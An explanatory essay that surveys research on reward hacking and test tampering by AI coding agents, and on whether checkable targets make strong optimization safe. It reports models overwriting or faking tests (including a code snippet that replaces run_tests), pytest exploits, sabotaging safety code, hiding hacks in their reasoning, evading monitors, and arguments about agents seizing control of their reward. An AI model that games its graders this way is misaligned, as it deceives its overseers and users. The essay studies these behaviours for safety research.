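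For AlphaZero, this explanation depends on the action space, because training could not reward tampering when no legal move allowed it. In the earlier thought experiment, once "record a win" became a legal move, training quickly made it a habit. Training history can be a cause separate from the action space only among systems that can access their graders.

### How one accident becomes a habit

*Steering RL Training*, a project from the MATS research program, followed this process in Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. The model practiced on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the answer. It didn't mention that an answer could define its own `run_tests()` and so replace the real one. For the sorting task, such an answer might be:

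```python
def sort_list(x):
    return x

def run_tests():
    pass
```

This is test tampering because the second function replaces the grader with one that checks nothing. *Steering RL Training* found that before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers.

The training method, called GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 16 problems.
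2. The grader scores every answer.
3. The algorithm compares each score *r* with the other scores for the same problem, and calculates an advantage *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one.

At a rate of 0.09 percent, an attempted exploit appears about once every four rounds of 256 answers. How strongly training reinforces it depends on how hard the problem is. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and one answer passes by overwriting the tests while the other 15 fail honestly, the exploit's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each honest failure gets −0.26. If 12 of the 15 honest answers had passed, the exploit's advantage would be only 0.48. A successful exploit is therefore reinforced about eight times as strongly on the hard problem as on the easy one.

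The next round contains slightly more exploits, and training reinforces those too. Once all 16 answers to a problem overwrite the tests, they get the same score, so the advantage is zero and the reward does not push the model back toward honest work.

In every run with the loophole, Qwen3-4B's hacks began to outnumber its correct answers after about 80 to 100 rounds. Afterwards, about 79 percent of its answers passed only because they overwrote the tests. Another 14 percent overwrote the tests even though the solution was correct and would have passed anyway. This looks more like a habit than a calculated response to a difficult problem. The evaluation used several names for the test function, so the model had not simply memorized one.

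A second copy of the model was trained on the same problems without the loophole. When it later had the chance to overwrite the tests, it did so about 0 percent of the time. The two copies started with the same knowledge and had the same opportunity at the end, so the difference came from training. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding an exploit can cause tampering. The model also wrote no reasoning before its answers, so it didn't need to reason in writing about the grader to tamper with the tests.

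### A leaky evaluator and a strict one

Some exploits are too obscure for a small model to find by accident. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied the three described earlier that fool pytest, a common testing tool: stopping the program early, redefining equality and adding a `conftest.py` file.

Hu and colleagues trained four open-weight models for 500 steps on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems. The models were the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The reward came from a leaky evaluator that ran submissions inside pytest. The researchers also used a strict evaluator, only for auditing, which defeats all three exploits by running each solution in a separate process and comparing its output as plain text.

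In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the exploits. The share of submissions that passed the leaky evaluator rose in all four models, while the share that passed the strict one stayed near zero, so almost every pass was an exploit. Prompts that forbade hacking delayed it and made it somewhat less common, but the models still learned to hack.

In the other version, the prompt didn't mention hacking. The models had instead trained on about 47,000 invented documents that described the exploits and called them misaligned. Again, the pass rate under the leaky evaluator rose above the strict rate in all four models. The two Qwen models also sometimes passed the strict evaluator, mostly by hard-coding the expected answers. The strict evaluator was protected against the three exploits but was still incomplete because it used the same test inputs.

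For two of the models, Hu and colleagues also tried the reinforcement learning without the documents, and the documents without the reinforcement learning. The resulting models rarely passed even the leaky evaluator, so in these models the habit required both knowledge of the exploit and a reward for using it. The documents explained how the exploits work and that developers object to them, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of programming knowledge from that of situational awareness. But knowing about the objections probably didn't encourage the models to cheat.

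Training didn't erase that knowledge. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack under a prompt saying that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. It still identified the exploits as reward hacks when asked about them in general, but when asked about using them itself, it often described them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

### Anthropic's experiments on its own training tasks

A paper Anthropic published in November 2025 examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Researchers told the model about the same three pytest exploits, either in its prompt or through invented documents. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, on which the exploits worked.

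As expected, the model learned to cheat. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback improved its behavior in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

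Anthropic then varied the wording of the prompt during training. Strict warnings against reward hacking led to much more of this wider misbehavior, while prompts that allowed hacking greatly reduced it. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to connect cheating with deception and sabotage. If so, what a model learns from an exploit depends on both the reward and how the model understands the situation. Permission limits the side effects of learning to cheat, but it isn't meant to stop the model from learning the exploit.

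These results only partly carried over to other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026, using four open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). All four learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits. When only documents, not the prompt, described the exploits, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

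The wider misbehavior was inconsistent. One of the worst models tried to frame a colleague in 65 percent of samples in one test, but rarely misbehaved in the others. Permissive wording had no clear benefit. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize three exploits, but a wider variety might teach it a general tendency to seek reward.

Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up used that kind of variety, training a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own environments. In each, a model had cheated during real training or reviewers had found a way to cheat. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it took harmful actions to succeed at its tasks and was willing to tamper with its own reward function.

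The starting checkpoint and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations than the model trained on flawed tasks. The public models are a useful second comparison because the starting checkpoint had also had less reinforcement learning of any kind. But all 80 environments were hackable, a far higher share than in normal training. The experiment therefore shows that flawed tasks can produce a model that tampers, but it can't show how much of the tampering by released models comes from such tasks. Anthropic says that flawed tasks contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior but are not its only cause.

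### What changes cheating without further training

How often a finished model cheats depends heavily on the task and on what the agent has just seen. If training were the whole explanation, the rate would be fairly steady.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a collection of text games with an imitation file system. The researchers planted exploits in the files, such as a hidden solution or a bug in the game's code, and the software recorded whenever an agent used one. Using most of these exploits is reward hacking but not tampering.

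For most models and games, cheating increased with difficulty. The researchers made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle harder by adding disks. A habit formed in training could produce this pattern, since exploits help most on hard problems. But an agent without such a habit would also have more reason to look for a shortcut when honest attempts fail.

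Memory also mattered. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but after using it once they almost always used it again. The researchers call this addictive. A simpler explanation is that the first hack shows the agent where to find the answers, so later hacks take less effort. Two other models never cheated in this set-up.

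Vaid's experiments show how far an example can change an agent's behavior. The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench, and their instructions forbade changing the tests or special-casing them. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, usually labeled accepted or rejected. The main results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, drawn from several experiments, were:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
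|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it (nearly always rejected) | 34% |

The model's weights were the same throughout. The example may have worked partly by showing agents how to cheat, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the record called it accepted, so the label mattered too. Even without an example, one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68.

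The effect didn't always last. In the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. An example in an agent's context can therefore temporarily have the same effect as a trained habit, but Qwen3-4B's habit was in its weights and carried over to every new task.

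Vaid counted special-casing as cheating, so the 94 percent is not a rate of test tampering. To study the spread of tampering, Hu and colleagues showed other models code from the agents they had trained. After seeing ten examples from one of these agents, Claude Opus 4.7 used a confirmed pytest exploit in 85 percent of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 percent. All three are capable programmers, so they probably differ in their willingness to use the exploit. Flawed training tasks, training against cheating, or both may explain that difference.

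### What penalties during training can achieve

Fixing a flawed task removes the reward for cheating, but developers don't find every flaw. They can also detect cheating during training and penalize it. *Steering RL Training* tested this on Qwen3-4B with a detector that was always right. The final rate of reward hacking was about 0 percent with a penalty for each hack, and 0.9 percent when the flagged answers were excluded from training instead. In both cases, the model also became better at honest programming than the copy trained without the loophole.

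Real detectors make mistakes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used the same model, Qwen3-4B, and the same kind of loophole. As detectors, they tried language models that judged the code and probes that read Qwen3-4B's internal activity. With simple penalties based on either detector, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and some models learned to evade detection.

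An artificial detector that was right 90 percent of the time worked better than real ones that had scored as well or better before training. Its mistakes were random, so the model could not learn a pattern from them. The rewards show why this helps. Code that ran earned 0.5 points and a pass earned 3 more. If being flagged costs 3 points, a hack earns on average

0.5 + 3 − (0.9 × 3) = 0.8.

An honest attempt passed about 35 percent of the time, and the detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of attempts, so it earned

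0.5 + (0.35 × 3) − (0.1 × 3) = 1.25.

Honesty earns a higher reward here. But if the model finds a kind of hack that the detector always misses, that hack earns 3.5 points, and training reinforces it just as it reinforced the original exploit.

Wong and colleagues also found that including easier problems reduced hacking, with or without a detector. This fits the calculation for GRPO, in which an exploit gains much less when honest answers to the same problem also pass. Better-designed interventions did well in two other settings that didn't involve test tampering, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis or by inventing facts for a biography. Some of these interventions kept reward hacking at its level before training.

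Giving the model permission to cheat during training worked well in Anthropic's study, but it gave Qwen3-4B only modest and unreliable protection. *Steering RL Training* used training prompts that allowed hacking, then removed that permission and measured whether the model still overwrote the tests. Anthropic mainly measured deception and sabotage, so the two results don't conflict.

### Does a low rate mean that the model has changed?

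A low measured rate of cheating can mean that a model has lost the tendency to cheat, or that it cheats in situations the measurement doesn't cover. Which is more likely depends on how the researchers measured the rate.

Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to count hacks. Among the confirmed hacks by Hu and colleagues' document-trained models, the two Qwen models hid or disguised the exploit in their reasoning about 30 percent of the time, and Llama and Gemma nearly always did, although the reward didn't encourage concealment. Golechha and colleagues similarly saw models reason about solving a problem honestly and then submit a hack.

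Checks on the code itself are harder to evade. A correct program fails the faulty test in Vaid's problems, so if Claude Opus 5.5 had cheated to pass it, the cheating would have left a trace. The model might still have recognized that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. The problems come from a public benchmark, and Ghosh's notices about reviewers had a large effect on the related model Claude Sonnet 5.5.

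Broader audits can miss the problem. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Richard Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid et al., 2026) describes more fully the model that Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments. The model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or no way to earn reward by misbehaving, and ordinary alignment tests barely revealed a problem. It could behave well in those evaluations without planning to deceive anyone, because it had nothing to gain from misbehaving. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits didn't warn of misalignment as severe as its models later showed in cybersecurity incidents.

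Training against cheating could produce the same ambiguity. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that alignment training might teach a model that graders want good behavior without changing its values. Such a model would behave well as long as it saw a grader, but might behave differently without one. OpenAI calls models reward-seeking whether they value a grader's approval for its own sake or pursue it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification, and the two kinds could look identical in a test.

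A low rate can also simply mean that the test put the model under too little pressure. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the pytest exploits on its first attempt. When its first submission failed and it received the error report, it used an exploit in up to 30 percent of cases, depending on whose code it had seen.

The clearest case of a real difference in disposition is the copy of Qwen3-4B trained with a perfect detector. The final evaluation ran without the detector, gave the model a working loophole, and checked its code against the real tests. The model still hacked about 0 percent of the time. Hacking had stayed rare throughout its training, so it had probably never formed a habit to conceal.

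## Does a checkable target make strong optimization safe?

AlphaZero needed no cheating detector and no prompt against cheating, although its training optimized it hard for a single number. One could draw a general lesson from its record:

1. Superhuman game-playing and discovery systems, such as AlphaZero and AlphaTensor, optimize very hard.
2. Their targets are formal, and a machine can check them cheaply.
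3. They haven't tampered with their scores or done other harm of this kind.
4. Therefore, strong optimization of checkable targets is safe.

The statements about these systems are accurate as far as anyone has reported, except for AlphaEvolve, which has fooled its evaluators. But the conclusion also assumes that these systems behaved well because their targets were checkable. Coding agents weaken that assumption. A machine can check whether a program passes its tests about as easily as it can check for checkmate, and developers strongly optimize agents to pass them, yet agents have edited the tests and altered the timers.

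AlphaZero's clean record is also limited evidence about other systems. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a "lab mice problem", in which safe behavior by less capable AI systems may be a poor guide to how more capable ones will behave. AlphaZero is superhuman at chess, but it can't edit files or mislead anyone, so its record doesn't show how systems with those abilities would behave.

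A defender of the argument could reply that the developers' real target is working software, which no machine can easily check, rather than passing tests. This is reasonable, but it means checkability is not the deciding feature, because the tests were checkable too. The argument then depends on the check being complete, so that it passes only what the designer wanted, and protected, so that the system can't alter the verdict.

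### Chess rules, unit tests, timers and proofs

| Check | Checkable? | Complete? | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess rules applied to the final position | Yes | Yes, if the designer wants wins under those rules | Yes for AlphaZero, but not for an agent that can edit the game's files |
| Unit tests | Yes | Only if they cover every case that matters | Only if neither the agent nor its code can reach them |
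| Timer | Yes | No, because a useless program can be fast | Not if the program runs in the same process as the clock |
| Lean proof | Yes | Yes for the theorem as stated, which may not be the one intended | Yes, if a separate program rechecks the finished proof |

All four are checkable, so checkability can't explain why agents exploit some of them and not others. Whether a check prevents exploitation also depends on the system being checked. AlphaZero couldn't change the rules of chess, but o1-preview got around them by rewriting the file that stored the position.

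### How many wrong functions pass 20 tests?

Unit tests are rarely complete because so many different programs can pass them. A function that takes ten bits and returns one bit has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs and can return 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different functions of this kind.

Each test fixes the output for one input. After 20 distinct tests, the outputs for the other 1,004 inputs are still free, so the number of functions that pass is

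2¹⁰²⁴ / 2²⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰⁴,

or about 10³⁰². Only one of them is the function the developer intended. Each further test halves the number, and it takes all 1,024 tests to leave a single function. That is feasible for ten bits, but a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

Testing is usually more reliable than the count suggests, because programmers write short, general programs rather than picking functions at random. Few such programs pass 20 tests by accident. Merge sort, for example, passes the three cases in the earlier `test.py` and also sorts every other list.

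Strong optimization makes passing the tests weaker evidence that code is correct. Suppose a function is wrong on 100 of the 1,024 inputs. It will pass all of 20 randomly chosen tests about one time in eight, so a developer who writes one such function will probably discover the mistake. A search that tries 1,000 different functions of this kind will find about 125 that pass, and their test results will be the same as a correct function's.

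### Large programs that pass their visible tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far a program can fall short of its specification while passing its tests. They asked coding agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines).

Each program had two sets of tests. The agent could run the visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so a correct program should pass both sets. The measure is

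gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

All the models could pass nearly all of the visible tests. But the gap at the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, or about 50 points from the smallest program to the largest. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

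The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that should translate C code into processor instructions. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler just matched each test program to its stored result. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

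Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features failed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count every gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, but a program that fails the harder hidden tests may be the agent's honest best effort. *SpecBench* is therefore better evidence that the tests are incomplete than that agents tend to cheat. Incomplete tests alone weaken the safety argument, because a program can score well without doing what the developer wanted.

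Adding more tests didn't reliably help. When the visible tests also combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points.

More optimization often widened the gap between the visible and hidden scores. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the small program on its own, and the hidden score was the training speed of a whole AI model that used it. The success rate on the visible score was 26.4 points higher than on the hidden score after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100 steps. Some of this gap may come from honest work with no practical benefit, since speeding up a small part of a large job barely affects the total time.

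Even careful human supervision doesn't make a test suite complete. Claude Opus 4.6, under continuous human guidance, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passes a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. In *SpecBench*, the compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. The suite used to develop it contained only valid programs.

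The 83.3 percent pass rate on hidden tests probably overstates how well the compiler works, because 150 of the 299 tests came from the suite it already passed. It failed about 50 hidden tests, so it passed only about two thirds of the other 149.

### Why a fixed check stops working

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed grader can stay effective as the model being trained improves. A grader only approximates what the developer wants, and training teaches the model to exploit the difference. The Qwen Team therefore concludes that developers have to keep improving the grader along with the model.

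Its evidence includes training runs on software repairs in a partly hardened environment. The team had removed later changes from each project's history, since these could reveal the fix, and disabled network access where the task didn't require it. It then compared how often runs with different behaviors passed:

| Behavior | Share of runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
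| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The model still tried to tamper, although runs with tampering passed less often than average. This doesn't prove tampering was useless, because the model may have tried it mainly on tasks it couldn't solve. Runs that retrieved a solution passed more often. Protecting the grader can't prevent this, because the retrieved repair may be correct, and a correct repair should pass the tests.

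The team responded with a monitor that examined each run's commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looked for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. However, the same monitor identified shortcuts in both training and measurement, so passes that used tricks it missed would count as passes without shortcuts.

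*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem as independent support. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program sorts every list correctly, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program does. A developer could ask for a sorting function together with a Lean proof that its output is always in order and contains the same numbers as its input. The agent's job would be harder, but checking the proof would establish those two properties for every input. It would not cover anything the developer forgot to specify, such as memory use.

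### Narrow services and STEM AI

The theorists Eric Drexler and Evan Hubinger have each described ways to get advanced work from AI without building a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposes thinking of superintelligent AI as a large collection of services, rather than as a single rational agent pursuing its own goals, which is how researchers often picture it. Each service delivers a limited result, using limited resources in a limited time. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, he described research and development as a set of fairly narrow technical tasks that AI can automate.

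AlphaTensor fits this description well, but so does a coding agent given an hour to fix one bug, and agents with similar tasks have tampered with their tests. Limits on time and resources reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its grader complete or protect it from tampering. This doesn't refute Drexler's main point, because an agent that edits a test file need not have any long-term goals.

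*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The model would then have little opportunity to learn about people, including its designers.

STEM AI would remove most of a model's situational awareness, but preventing tampering would also require a grader the model couldn't affect. The tomato-watering agents altered their observations without knowing anything about their designers.

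Hubinger worries that narrow systems may be less useful than general ones. How much this matters depends on whether general systems are practical and whether the economy needs them. Developers have mostly chosen general systems for programming. Today's coding agents are language models trained on huge amounts of human writing, which STEM AI's training would exclude.

### Does a hard task require general planning?

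Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that AI can do the hardest work while remaining narrow. In his view, a system that solves hard enough problems has to predict the consequences of possible actions and choose the ones that lead to its goal, which he calls consequentialism. A system with a general form of this ability could treat its grader, computer and developers as means to its goal.

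Chess looks like a counterexample, and alignment researchers have debated it on an online forum. Chess is hard for people, but programmers know how to specify the search for good moves, and a program can play superbly without planning about anything else. One participant accepted that a more agent-like system might do better at many tasks, but argued that a system can often do a task very well without this broader planning, so training for good performance won't necessarily produce it.

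Another participant imagined asking an AI adviser for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The adviser suggests asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster then loses on purpose because he realizes that the player knows about his affair. This plan is more reliable than a list of good moves, which could fail if the player fell ill or got overconfident.

The result would be a win under the rules of chess, so a program that checked only the final position would accept it. AlphaZero could never find this plan because it can only choose moves. AlphaZero and the adviser have the same goal, and the danger comes from the adviser's much wider choice of actions.

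AlphaTensor's discoveries are evidence that narrow search can solve some hard research problems. They are weaker evidence that it can do work such as running a software project, because nobody has reduced that work to a fixed list of moves.

### Agents that aim for a high grade

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, distinguishes between using a grader to train an agent and building an agent whose goal is the grade. He compares a child who wants to work hard and behave well with one who wants his mother to judge that he does. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets smarter, he has more reason to look for ways to fool her.

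Even if the grader is protected, an agent that searches a huge range of plans for the highest grade will tend to find plans that the grader overrates, for the same reason that a large search finds faulty functions that pass 20 tests.

Turner expects this to happen with simple goals, such as tic-tac-toe, as well as complicated ones. He has in mind a superintelligent agent that can choose almost any plan in the real world. A program that can only mark one of nine squares has no such plans to search, and its result is easy to check against the rules. On this view, a simple goal does not make a grader safe if the agent has a wide enough choice of plans.

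Turner prefers agents that value the task itself. Ordinary training to make agents more capable may not produce this, because in Højmark and colleagues' experiments, o3 increasingly acted to satisfy its grader as training went on.

### When would an agent interfere with its reward?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to take control of its reward. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

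Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can find out which is right by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it does, the reward matches the number on the paper. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera records and stopping anyone from interfering.

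The argument rests on six assumptions. Applying them to the systems in this comparison gives roughly the following picture:

| Assumption about the agent | AlphaZero at chess | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| It forms theories about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | No | Sometimes, when they read the grader's code |
| It plans rationally and sees the value of testing its theories | No, it plans only chess moves | Partly |
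| It doesn't start with an overwhelming preference for the intended explanation | No | Probably, when the grader is in view |
| It can experiment cheaply | No | Yes, often with a single command |
| Its actions are varied enough to let it take control of its reward | No | Often enough to change a test, but not to keep control |
| It can defeat people who try to stop it | No | Not in general |

Cohen discusses why a chess agent would prefer the intended explanation of its reward. "I get a reward for winning" is a much simpler theory than one that involves the Earth, a computer and a program that could be made to report a false win, so a rational chess agent would not spend any time on the second. But an agent that works on computers already needs to understand files and programs, so a theory involving the grader adds little complexity.

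Coding agents don't have to meet all six of Cohen's assumptions to tamper. His agent runs an experiment to find out whether it can control its reward, whereas Qwen3-4B overwrote its tests by accident and training reinforced the behavior. The stronger assumptions matter for his more alarming conclusion, that an advanced agent would seek enough power to secure its reward permanently.

One interviewer asked whether developers could show the agent the paper trick a few times during training and tell it that this was not the real reward. Cohen replied that the developers would need some way to signal this, such as pressing a button. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. Similarly, in the experiments with imperfect detectors, some models learned to hack in ways that avoided a penalty.

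The interviewers also raised Turner's objection that a trained agent does not necessarily want reward. Reward may instead shape an agent the way a breeder shapes dogs, without the dogs knowing the breeder's criteria. Cohen accepts that an agent trained for one narrow task may never think about reward. But an agent that can succeed at a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, which gives it a reason to interfere with that observation. Coding agents are in a similar position because each new project comes with its own tests.

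### Would a complete, protected check be enough?

Suppose a developer asks an agent to prove a correctly stated theorem in Lean, and a flawless kernel on a separate, secure machine checks the proof. This check is complete and protected, so the agent can earn a high score only with a valid proof. The argument from superhuman systems then holds for the quality of the result, however hard the agent optimizes.

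The kernel can't detect how the agent found the proof. The agent might have copied it from another researcher's private account or taken over other people's computers to run a longer search. OpenAI's models may have done something like this in the Hugging Face break-in. A perfect grader would have accepted a correct answer from any source.

A developer could add rules about the agent's methods, but the check would then have to cover everything the agent did, and no kernel can verify that. AlphaZero avoids this problem because it can only choose from a short list of moves, so it can pursue a win only by playing the game. Restoring the safety argument for an agent with a shell therefore requires both a complete, protected check and limits on what the agent can do.

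Those limits and the protection itself depend on the security of the machines involved, and at least one model has already tried to reach its evaluators' infrastructure.
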